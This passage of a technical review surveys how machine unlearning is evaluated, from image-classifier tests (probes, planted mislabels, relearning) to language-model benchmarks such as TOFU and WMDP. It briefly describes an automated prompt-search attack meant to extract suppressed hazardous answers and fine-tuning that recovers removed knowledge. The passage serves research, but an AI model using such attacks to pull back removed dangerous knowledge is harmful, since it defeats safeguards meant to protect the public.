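where N is the size of the forget set, C the number of classes, N_c the number of forget points in the class and τ a setting that the developer chooses. It then raises the size of tanh(z) to the power 1/B. For example, suppose a forget set of 1,000 images covers ten classes and only 20 of the images are cats. With τ = 1, B is 5, and a cat half a standard deviation above the mean gets a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.46. In the most concentrated CIFAR-100 deletion, this adjustment reduced the error in the least affected classes from 18.8 points below the retrained model's accuracy to 13.0.

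Overall accuracy on the forget set was much closer to the target. Yu and colleagues deleted an uneven 10 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs with 200 labels. The retrained model labelled 25.63 per cent of the forget set correctly, FaLW 25.70 per cent and SalUn 22.68 per cent. FaLW's test accuracy was 49.11 per cent, within 0.3 points of the retrained model's. When they deleted 40 per cent of CIFAR-10, FaLW's accuracy on the forget set was 65.64 per cent, against 65.94 per cent for the retrained model.

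These are averages, and a class average can be the wrong target for an individual photograph. The held-out mean can also shift, because it comes from the model being edited. If unlearning makes the model worse at recognising all cats, the held-out mean falls too, and a forget point that has been pushed too low can look normal. A developer can guard against this by recording the held-out mean before the edit and checking afterwards that it has not dropped more than the deletion would explain.

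### Testing the forget set as a group

The split-half independence test estimates no target for any individual prediction. It classifies a whole group of examples as trained on or not, using only the unlearned model and two reference groups. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* sets it out as follows:

1. Take a group of examples from the forget set and split it at random into two equal halves.
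2. Run the model on both halves and record its representations or outputs.
3. Calculate the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence between two sets of paired observations.
4. Shuffle the second half and recalculate. Repeat this 200 times to get a distribution of values.
5. Do the same for a group of retained examples and a group of test examples.
6. If the forget group's distribution is closer to the test group's, count it as forgotten.

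With n examples in each half, the criterion is

HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

K lists how similar the model's representations are for each pair of examples in the first half, and L does the same for the second. H subtracts the averages, and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. The value is high when similar pairs in one half tend to correspond to similar pairs in the other.

The paper's explanation is that the training examples have all influenced the same model's weights, which makes their representations depend on one another. The proof has a gap. It cancels several terms because the two halves are independent draws once the split is fixed, but the same step would cancel the term it keeps. Shuffling is also a problem for this explanation because it breaks up any real pairing between the halves. The average HSIC over all possible shuffles depends only on how spread out the representations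 are within each half. The test may therefore detect that a model spreads out its training examples differently from unseen ones, which is a useful signal but not evidence of dependence.

It works in many cases. The paper tested it on models retrained after 10 per cent of the training data was deleted, and the right answer is known for these models. The table gives the F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

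| Dataset and network | 400 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| House numbers, AllCNN | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

For the smaller groups with AllCNN, a simpler network, the test was no more useful than always answering "trained on", which would score 0.67. The choice of reference groups also matters, because some random choices failed to show the expected difference between trained and unseen data.

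The paper then applied the test to unlearned ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. It drew 100 groups of 1,000 images from the forget set and counted how many the test classed as unseen.

| Model | Accuracy on forget set (%) | Groups classed as unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3 | 87 |
| Random labelling | 98.6 | 84 |
| SalUn | 98.5 | 52 |
| Unrolling SGD | 99.2 | 3 |

Unrolling SGD, a method that estimates and reverses the effect of the forget set on training, did almost nothing by this measure, although a simple membership inference attack gave the same result for it as for the retrained model. Random labelling almost matched retraining, even though its accuracy on the forget set was five points too high. A method can therefore do well on the forget set as a whole and still make large errors on individual examples. The test also needs hundreds of examples, so it can't assess the deletion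 of a single photograph.

### Planting examples with a known target

Another approach uses examples whose target is obvious, so it doesn't have to be estimated. Before training, an evaluator adds examples that teach the model something false. Nothing in the retain set supports the falsehood, so a model retrained without those examples would not have learned it.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, propose a version called the interclass confusion test:

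1. Choose two classes, preferably similar ones such as cats and dogs, and take the same number of training images from each.
2. Swap their labels, so that these cats are labelled "dog" and these dogs "cat".
3. Train the original model on all the data, including the swapped images.
4. Ask the unlearning method to remove the swapped images.
5. Count how often the model still calls a cat a dog or a dog a cat, both on the swapped images and on test images.

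In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, cat and dog labels were swapped on 2,000 of the 4,000 training images in each class. With half the labels wrong, the original model's training data contain no general pattern that links cat images to the label "cat" rather than "dog". Once the mislabeled images are correctly removed, the remaining labels are all right, and the model should be able to tell the two apart.

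Here the two measurements, which usually conflict, should rise together. The prediction on a cat mislabeled as a dog should shift sharply from "dog" to "cat", and the same change makes the model more accurate on test images of cats and dogs. A method that only destroys information can't achieve this, because the model has to learn a distinction that the original lacked. Goel and colleagues conclude that a method that never uses the retain set will struggle with such a request.

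The researchers used the confusion test on a network with 110 layers. When they retrained only the last layer from scratch, the model passed an easier test based on deleting a whole class, but the confusion test still detected the effects of the swapped labels on both the swapped images and the test images. These effects faded as the researchers retrained more layers, so the last layer alone does not hold all of the forget set's influence.

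The count of swapped labels can mislead without ordinary test accuracy beside it, because a classifier that guesses at random among ten labels calls only about 10 per cent of cats dogs, which could pass for successful unlearning. Goel and colleagues saw something similar when they deleted a whole class from a five-class dataset. Amnesiac unlearning reduced the share of deleted images the model still recognised from 98.0 to 22.3 per cent, but the model's error on test images rose to 74.3 per cent, close to the 80 per cent expected from random guessing.

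Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Really Unlearned?*, use planted examples to check whether a possibly dishonest provider has unlearned data. They point out that in most checks the user queries the model with the same examples they asked to have deleted, so the provider knows which answers to change. Fine-tuning the model to give suitable answers on those examples takes less work than unlearning them.

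In the IndirectVerify scheme, the user makes small changes to some trigger samples and contributes them to the training data, which causes the trained model to mislabel a different input, the reaction sample. To find these changes, the scheme adjusts the triggers until their loss gradients point in the same direction as the gradient for the reaction sample with the wrong label. Each training step that fits the triggers then also pushes the model towards giving the reaction sample that label. The user later asks the provider to delete the triggers and queries only the reaction sample. If its predicted label changes, this is evidence that the provider has removed the triggers' influence.

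This would catch the owner described earlier who keeps a list of deleted records and returns wrong labels for them, because the reaction sample is not on the list. The drawback is that a user deliberately introduces an error into a model that other people rely on.

Results on planted examples are a poor guide to ordinary ones, most of which need only a small change in prediction. A method that changes every forget point's prediction a lot, as random labelling and SalUn do, can pass the planted test but change predictions too much on ordinary photographs. Goel and colleagues say that a method must pass their test if it claims to handle any deletion, but that passing doesn't guarantee it has unlearned. An evaluator also has to plant the examples before training, so the test can't be used for an unforeseen deletion request on a model already in use.

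### Checking one deletion request

Suppose a developer has to delete one photograph of a cat from a classifier and must choose between a gentle edit and a strong one. The numbers below are invented, but each step uses a method from the experiments above.

1. Estimate the target. The developer has 64 models trained earlier on random halves of the data, which can serve every request. About 32 of them trained on the photograph and 32 did not. The average log-odds score for "cat" is 4.4 in the first group and 2.8 in the second, so removal should lower the score by about 1.6. The original model's score is 4.6, which makes the target 3.0. Individual models in each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.8.
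2. Compare the observed shift with the target shift. A shift that is too large counts against an edit as much as one that is too small.
3. Check the test images nearest to the photograph. The developer takes the 100 with the most similar representations and uses the same two groups of models to estimate how many the classifier should still label correctly.
4. Put the unedited model through the same measurements and report it alongside.

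| | Unedited model | Gentle edit | Strong edit | Estimated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "cat" | 4.6 | 3.3 | −2.2 | 3.0 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Shift in score | 0 | −1.3 | −6.8 | −1.6 |
| Nearest 100 test images correct | 91 | 90 | 74 | 90 |
| Accuracy on all 10,000 test images (%) | 93.50 | 93.48 | 93.30 | about 93.5 |

The strong edit makes the most visible change and lowers test accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is less than one standard error. But it moves the prediction more than four times as far as it should and loses 17 of the 100 nearest test images, whereas correct removal would lose about one. The gentle edit is close to the target on every row.

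This estimate of the target shift is probably too large, because models trained on half the data have fewer similar photographs to learn from. For one request, 64 half-sized training runs also take far more compute than retraining once, so they make sense only if many requests will share them. A developer without that much compute could train a small teacher on the photograph's neighbours and use held-out cat photographs as a rough check on its prediction.

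The unedited model is harder to distinguish from the target because its score is two standard deviations away, so a single reading can't rule out that a model with this score never saw the photograph. Averaging over several models helps. The developer can apply the gentle edit to each of the 32 half-data models that trained on the photograph, which takes little compute, and compare their average score with that of the 32 models that did not. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.2. If the edit did nothing, the averages would differ by 1.6, or about eight standard errors.

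## Passing both tests while the data's influence remains

A classifier's final layer turns an image's representation into one score for each label. A developer can change the prediction on a forget point and keep test accuracy by editing only that layer, while the earlier layers still compute the same representation. PRUNE's patch is an extreme case because it left every original weight in place.

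Most of the evidence comes from experiments that delete a whole class, where correct removal should reduce accuracy on that class to about zero. This evidence needs careful interpretation because a network never trained on aeroplanes may still represent them differently from birds and ships.

### Editing only the final layer

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, deleted one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier by retraining only its final layer. They spent 6.2 seconds training this layer to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class's probability set to zero. The resulting model never gave the forgotten images their old label, and its test accuracy was within 0.42 points of that of a model retrained without that class. Compared with five established methods, this method came closest to retraining on a membership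 inference attack and second closest on output distance.

In *OPC*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) removed three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes without any training steps, by solving a single least-squares problem for the final layer. The targets were scores of zero for forgotten images and the usual labels for the rest. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 0.4 per cent on the forget set and rose from 94.4 to 95.3 per cent on test images of the other seven classes.

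*An Illusion of Unlearning?* explains why this is so easy. Late in training, the representations of a class's images cluster around their average, μ, and the final layer's weight vector for that class points in the same direction as μ. The averages of different classes lie as far apart as possible. With ten classes and averages scaled to length 1, the inner product of any two is −1/9, or about −0.11. A label's score is the inner product of its weight vector with the image's representation.

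Suppose gradient ascent removes class k while the representations stay fixed. The paper proves that the new weight vectors are

w_k = −(1 − γ)μ_k for the forgotten class

w_i proportional to αμ_i + βμ_k for each retained class i

where α, β and γ are between 0 and 1. The following scores take α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 and place every image exactly at its class average.

| Image and label | Score before | Score after |
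|---|---|---|
| Forgotten image, its own label | 1 | −0.50 |
| Forgotten image, any other label | −0.11 | 0 |
| Retained image, its own label | 1 | 0.89 |
| Retained image, forgotten label | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Retained image, any other retained label | −0.11 | −0.11 |

The model now gives the forgotten images' own label its lowest score and still assigns the retained images their own labels. When the researchers restricted seven unlearning methods to the final layer, all seven reduced accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 0.01 per cent or less. Accuracy on test images from the other classes stayed between 93.1 and 94.5 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent for the original model.

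### Recovering a forgotten class

A linear probe tests what a representation still contains. The evaluator freezes all the earlier layers, trains a new final layer on labelled images, and checks whether that layer can recognise the forgotten class.

Jeon and colleagues gave both unlearned and retrained models new final layers, trained on a random 2 per cent of the full training data, including images of the one deleted class. Models unlearned with random labelling, SalUn or Bad-T (which trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set) then correctly classified more than 82 per cent of test images of that class, compared with at most 41 per cent for the retrained model.

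They also estimated how much information each layer carries about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. If I_u, I_r and I_o are the totals over all layers for the unlearned, retrained and original models, their score is

(I_u − I_r) / (I_o − I_r)

A score of 0 means the unlearned model matches the retrained model, and a score of 1 means it matches the original. SCRUB scored −0.06 and SalUn scored 0.94. Both had almost zero accuracy on the forgotten class, and their test accuracies were 95.37 and 95.42 per cent, so an evaluator using only these two usual measurements would rate them equally.

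Jung and colleagues tested whether a single linear map could undo unlearning. They ran 12 existing methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, with three whole classes as the forget set:

1. Collect the original and unlearned models' representations of a small set of validation images, none of which were in the forget set.
2. Find the matrix W that minimises the total squared distance between the original representations and W times the unlearned ones. This took about six seconds.
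3. Apply W to the unlearned model's representations of the forgotten images and pass the result to the original model's final layer.

Accuracy on the forgotten classes rose substantially for nearly all the methods. A second version maps the unlearned representations directly to the labels, so it does not need the original model. It also worked on many of the methods. Its validation images must have included the forgotten classes, since the map could not otherwise learn their labels.

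*FG-OrIU* (2026) found a wider range when it trained new final layers on all the data, including the forgotten classes. For existing methods for handling a series of deletion requests, the new layers recovered between 15 and 70 per cent of the original performance.

### What a retrained model can recognise

These recoveries are evidence of failed removal only if they exceed what can be recovered from a retrained model. In the experiments by Jung and colleagues, the linear map recovered some accuracy even from the retrained model, though less than from most unlearned ones. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports probe accuracy for three whole-class deletions.

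| Model | CIFAR-10, one class (%) | CIFAR-100, one class (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| Random labelling | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 56.5 |

Without the probe, the four unlearned models in the table had at most 5.5 per cent accuracy on the forgotten classes. With it, all four were far more accurate than the retrained model on Tiny-ImageNet but less accurate on CIFAR-100, where the retrained model even beat the original. The middle column is noisy because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, but high probe accuracy clearly need not come from the deleted images. The network may have learned the relevant features from other classes.

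Another check, which gives a clearer result on CIFAR-10, assigns each image to the class whose average representation is nearest, without training a new layer. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 47.1 per cent for the retrained model, 80.3 for random labelling and 93.7 for SalUn, close to the original model's 94.0. After SalUn, images from the forgotten class still formed their own cluster.

### Representations that differ from every retrained model's

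A model can match a retrained model's outputs without matching its representations. *Erased, but Not Gone* proves this with a short construction. Suppose the final layer multiplies the representation by a matrix W, and z is a non-zero vector for which Wz = 0. Adding z to a retrained model's representation of every forgotten image leaves all the outputs unchanged, but anyone who can inspect the representations can see the difference. A layer that turns 512 features into ten scores has at least 502 independent vectors of this kind.

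The experiments deleted the whole aeroplane class from CIFAR-10. They compared representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two networks agree about which images are similar, with 1 meaning full agreement. The reference was ten retrained models. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class (%) | Accuracy on retain set (%) | CKA with retrained models, forgotten class |
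|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.35 | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0.00 | 98.74 | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 98.98 | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 97.87 | 0.087 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 97.39 | 0.603 |

Scores between pairs of retrained models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84, and all seven unlearning methods in the experiment fell outside that range. SCRUB and Amnesiac unlearning made the model's representations less similar to those of the retrained models than they were before unlearning.

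But an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one without retaining information about the forgotten data. A linear probe recognised the forgotten class 46.0 per cent of the time in SCRUB's model and 45.1 per cent in the retrained one. SCRUB seems to have rearranged the representations without leaving the class much easier to recognise. For Amnesiac unlearning, the probe's accuracy was 74.7 per cent, so some information about the class probably survived.

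### Relearning from a few examples

A relearning test measures how quickly a model regains what it was supposed to have lost. *Erased, but Not Gone* fine-tuned each model on five of the deleted aeroplane images until it recognised at least 90 per cent of test aeroplanes. The POUR-D method edits representations directly.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Test accuracy on other classes at recovery (%) |
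|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned aeroplanes faster than models never trained on them, and with less damage to the other classes. This is good evidence that some of the data's influence remained, although it rests on only three runs of each method. SCRUB's apparent speed means little, because a model that is wrong about every other class can reach 90 per cent on aeroplanes by calling everything an aeroplane.

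Failure to relearn does not prove removal either. The model treated with amnesiac unlearning never recovered, even though the probe could still recognise most aeroplanes. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows that the result can depend heavily on the relearning procedure. It used a form of gradient ascent to delete each CIFAR-10 class in turn from a vision transformer, then tried two relearning procedures, only one of which uses the source data. After deer were deleted, the two procedures reached 0.0 and 1.7 per cent accuracy on deer, while a linear probe reached 94.0 per cent. For birds, the procedure that uses the source data reached 0.1 per cent and the other reached 99.0 per cent.

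### Single photographs

All the recovery experiments so far deleted classes, and their results do not transfer directly to a single forget point. If a developer deletes one photograph of a cat, a model retrained without it can still recognize cats. A probe that labels the photograph "cat" therefore doesn't show whether the photograph still influences the unlearned model. The evaluator has to look for traces of that particular photograph, as U-LiRA does.

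One result for random deletion does show such a trace. Jung and colleagues designed their method, OPC, to remove more than retraining would. It trains normally on the retain set while pushing all the label scores for forgotten images towards zero, so that no label scores higher than another. They used it to delete a random tenth of the SVHN training images.

| Model | Accuracy on forget set (%) | Accuracy on test data (%) |
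|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2 | 92.7 |
| Retrained | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| OPC | 7.5 | 92.6 |

OPC would do extremely well on both measurements, with a very large prediction change on the forgotten images and no real loss of test accuracy. But the forgotten images were a random sample, so the model can get them wrong and the test images right only if its weights hold information about which images were in the forget set. Through that information, the deleted images still influence the model, though in a new way.

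OPC also changes the model's representations of the forgotten images more than retraining does. After three CIFAR-10 classes were deleted, the CKA similarity to the original model's representations of those images was 0.54 for the retrained model, 0.62 to 0.90 for the 12 existing methods, and 0.10 for OPC. OPC's score was the furthest from the retrained model's.

Reconstructing a deleted photograph can also be misleading evidence that its influence remains. Jung and colleagues ran an attack that searches for an image whose loss gradient matches a given one, and they supplied the true gradient of each forgotten image. The attack worked on almost every model, including the one retrained without those images, so the information must have come from the supplied gradient.

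Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a provider can pass output-based checks without removing anything inside the model, whether it is asked to forget whole classes or individual examples.

### The case for controlling outputs

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) reject closeness to a retrained model as the goal. They favor a model that trained on a person's data but is guaranteed not to reveal private information about them over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such information. On this view, information left in a representation matters only if it can affect what users see.

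The best argument for judging unlearning without retraining is that retraining may not deliver what people want. Generative models can reproduce copyrighted content they never trained on, and a classifier retrained without a photograph can still recognise it. Someone who wants a model to stop producing a certain output therefore has no reason to care what retraining would do.

They also argue that similar weights are weak evidence of similar behaviour. In the model f(x) = a·b·x, changing b by 0.01 changes the output for x = 1 by 0.01 if a is 1 and by 10 if a is 1,000. This is a good objection to measuring the distance between weights, but they also extend it to (ε, δ)-unlearning, where it is much weaker. That definition covers every set of models, including all those that output a certain phone number. If retraining produces such a model 1 per cent of the time, a method with ε = 0.1 and δ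 = 0.001 can do so at most about 1.2 per cent of the time. The guarantee is only relative to retraining, though, so if retraining produces such a model 60 per cent of the time, the unlearning method may do so just as often.

As a template for what they want, Alkhatib and colleagues use conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels. The simplest version works as follows:

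1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gives to the true label.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and find the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these values, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new input, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no larger than that value.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. If that is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. The true label will be in the set at least 90 per cent of the time, however good or bad the model is. Alkhatib and colleagues want similar guarantees for unlearning, such as a limit on how often a model reveals private information.

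This kind of guarantee holds on average over inputs like those in the calibration data. It does not cover an attacker who searches for unusual inputs, and it gives little assurance about any one photograph. It also no longer holds if someone obtains the weights and trains a new final layer.

Under this position, the user's requirement would set the desired prediction on the forget point, and retraining would no longer matter. A large change in that prediction could then be exactly right, and test accuracy would measure how much the change harmed predictions on other data.

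### The case for auditing the procedure

Thudi and colleagues start from the possibility of forged training records and reach a different conclusion. Alkhatib and colleagues also use this possibility to argue against the retraining standard. Suppose a model owner logs every batch and the weights after each step, and wants to pretend that a certain photograph was never in the training data.

1. Find each step whose batch contained the photograph.
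2. Look for a batch of other examples with almost the same average gradient. Because the gradient determines the step, this batch would have led to almost the same weights.
3. Write the substitute batch into the log.

The owner now has a log of a way to reach the same final weights without the photograph, but has not changed the model. The substitutes are harder to find when an auditor tolerates less numerical error. Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a model has unlearned the photograph, because training with or without it can produce the same weights. An auditor can check only that the owner ran a particular algorithm, and that algorithm has to be designed for outside scrutiny. SISA could be adapted for this if an auditor could verify which examples went into each portion of the data and watch the affected model being retrained.

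This argument also limits the representation studies. If an approximate method fails a comparison with many retrained models, that is evidence that it has not reproduced retraining, but passing does not prove what the owner did. *Erased, but Not Gone* treats a result within the retrained range only as a failure to detect a problem. Prediction change on the forget point and test accuracy are even weaker evidence. They can expose a badly executed edit, but an owner who did nothing may have a model whose predictions are close to the target.

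### Privacy, safety and correction

For a privacy request, the right test depends on who might look for the data and how. If outsiders can only query the model, its prediction on the forget point should be close to what retraining would give, because too large a shift can expose the deletion. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train a probe on the model's representations, so the test should cover those too. A regulator checking whether a company complied with an erasure request gains most from auditing the procedure, since the company may have an incentive to cheat.

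The case for output control is strongest when the goal is safety. A developer who wants a model to stop giving dangerous answers cares how often it gives them, and a model retrained without the removed data might still produce them from what it learned elsewhere. But output control works only while the developer controls access to the weights, because users who can fine-tune them may recover the knowledge, as researchers have done with language models.

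When unlearning is meant to correct mislabelled or poisoned data, the right target is usually a model retrained on the clean examples, and the unlearned model's outputs give most of the evidence needed. As in the interclass confusion test, a large prediction shift should come with higher test accuracy. Representations matter if the developer plans to reuse the network for another task, since a new final layer could bring back an error that the old one had hidden.

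## The same conflict in language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability. The forget point may be a passage, a fact about a person or a whole subject area. The prediction change is the fall in the probability of a known answer, or in the share of questions on the forgotten material that the model answers correctly. Scores on general benchmarks, such as exam questions and reasoning puzzles, replace test accuracy.

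An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Evaluators usually correct for this by taking P^(1/n), where P is the probability of the whole answer and n is its number of tokens. If each token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.9, P is about 0.35 but the corrected value is 0.9. A low value doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact, because the model may assign a higher probability to another wording of the same answer.

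Few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model. Some benchmarks therefore use a problem small enough that retraining is cheap, and others don't use a retrained model.

### Forgetting invented authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned two existing language models on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set contains the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent).

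The models' original training text contained nothing about these authors, so the models could only have learned about them through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the other authors gives a reference model that has never seen the forget set, without repeating the original training.

The comparison with this model uses a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = (average P^(1/n) of five wrong answers) / (P^(1/n) of a reworded correct answer)

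If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.3 and the reworded correct answer has a probability of 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. A model that retains the fact has a low ratio. Rewording the correct answer matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model trained on.

Maini and colleagues calculate what they call forget quality in three steps:

1. Find the truth ratio of every forget-set question in both the unlearned model and the reference model.
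2. For each possible ratio, compare the share of questions at or below it in the two models. Take the largest gap between these shares, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic.
3. Convert the gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality.

A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a detectable difference. Forget quality therefore measures how closely a model resembles the reference model, so a model that has forgotten too much scores as badly as one that has forgotten too little.

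Some later papers use a different measure. *KUDA* (2026) says that after successful forgetting the truth ratio should be about 1, meaning that the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It combines several properties of the model's output into a forgetting score, without using a reference model. But a model that was never trained on text about an author may still assign low probability to some wrong answers, so its ratios need not be near 1.

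The original test has weaknesses too. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the result depends heavily on whether the evaluator uses the original or the reworded answers. The KS statistic also does not depend on which question has which ratio, so errors can cancel if an unlearned model retains one fact too strongly and another too weakly.

### Why the lowest probability is the wrong target

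Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, including gradient ascent and training the model to say it does not know. With two authors to forget, general performance held up, but no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. With more authors, some models matched the reference but became unusable, and some wrote gibberish after only two passes through the forget set. In one run with ten authors to forget, word overlap with the correct answers fell sharply for the other invented authors, less for real authors and hardly at all for general facts. The linear model would predict this pattern, with the most damage closest to the forget set.

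Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe gradient ascent as notoriously unstable in large models and say that negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the collapse. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. Gradient ascent minimises ln r, which has no lower limit. In the form that Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, NPO minimises

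(2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

with β set to 0.1. This can't fall below zero. Its push on ln r, compared with that of gradient ascent, is 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which is 1 at the start. It drops to 0.77 when the answer has become a hundred times less likely and to 0.18 when it has become ten billion times less likely. A 33-token answer gets that far when each of its tokens becomes half as likely.

NPO still pushes every answer's probability down, whatever probability the reference model would give it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, found that a retrained model's log probabilities for the forgotten TOFU answers varied widely. In one example, they asked which of an invented author's books most reflected his father's work as a radiologist. The original model named the right book, the retrained model named another with "X-Ray" in its title, and a collapsed model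 repeated the word "keen". The original model gave these responses log probabilities of −0.007, −1.00 and −1.50. An objective that rewards the lowest value would favor the gibberish over the retrained model's answer.

### Removing a dangerous subject

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) aims instead to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It uses four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. There is no retrained model to compare against. A method succeeds if accuracy on these questions falls towards 25 per cent while scores on general benchmarks hold.

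They also introduced a method, CUT, which later became RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). CUT edits the model's representations of text instead of raising the loss on particular answers. Let M₀(x) be the original model's representation of a text x and M(x) the edited model's. CUT minimises

average ‖M(x_f) − (M₀(x_f) + c·h)‖² + α × average ‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

where x_f is hazardous text and x_r is ordinary text from Wikipedia. The vector h is the difference between the representations of two prompts, one calling the model a novice at a subject and the other calling it an expert. The settings c and α control how far the hazardous text moves and how firmly the ordinary text stays in place. RMU instead pushes representations of hazardous text towards one fixed vector.

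The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. MMLU is a set of exam questions in many subjects, and MT-Bench rates conversation.

| Test | Original | SCRUB | SSD | CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (%) | 65.5 | 45.2 | 55.2 | 29.3 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (%) | 42.9 | 38.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 |
| MMLU (%) | 58.5 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 57.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.09 | 5.48 | 7.20 |

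CUT reduced accuracy on both hazardous subjects to near chance and lowered MMLU accuracy by only 1.5 points. But the MMLU average hides damage to the subjects closest to the hazardous ones, as test accuracy did for couches in CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell steeply on introductory virology and computer security, though it was mostly preserved on college biology and college computer science.

Retraining could give the wrong target when a developer wants to remove a hazardous ability, whichever documents it came from. Suppose the developer deletes a thousand virology papers and retrains, and accuracy on the hazardous questions falls only from 65 to 60 per cent because textbooks and news reports contain much of the same information. An unlearned model that also scored 60 per cent would have removed the papers' influence perfectly but could still help an attacker.

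CUT's training fits this aim because Li, Pan and colleagues used related research papers and code documentation rather than the benchmark's questions. They then checked the result on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

Overshoot also does less harm here, because it cannot expose anyone's deletion request. A score well below 25 per cent would still be a bad sign, because avoiding right answers so consistently requires information about which answers are right.

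A score near chance doesn't show that only the targeted knowledge is gone, since the model may have lost all its abilities or may still contain the knowledge in a hidden form. Li, Pan and colleagues trained linear probes on the edited models' representations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack that searches for a prompt to extract an answer. The attack succeeded on the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the edited version after 2,500. They tested the attack on just one question from each subject.

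The researchers suggest giving the edited model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists. This makes the loss of nearby knowledge less harmful. The arrangement would not work for a privacy request, because the developer would still be running a model trained on the person's data.

### Newer methods under the same metrics

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods on TOFU using Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and OpenUnlearning, a software framework that applies the same metrics to every method. The methods include SimNPO, a simplified NPO; AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers; and SPUL and ICUL, which add material to the prompt without changing the weights.

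The last two columns give the largest gap, in percentage points, between the truth-ratio distributions of the unlearned and reference models. The gaps follow from the p-values and the number of questions, which is 40 for two authors and 400 for twenty.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Gap, 2 authors | Gap, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
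| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 15.0 | 5.5 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | 22.5 | 14 |

The four methods that edit weights did far better than the simple methods of 2024. They kept model utility, a combined score for the retained authors, real authors and general facts, between 0.48 and 0.53. At least on this benchmark, a method can now agree closely with the reference model without severely damaging the model's other abilities.

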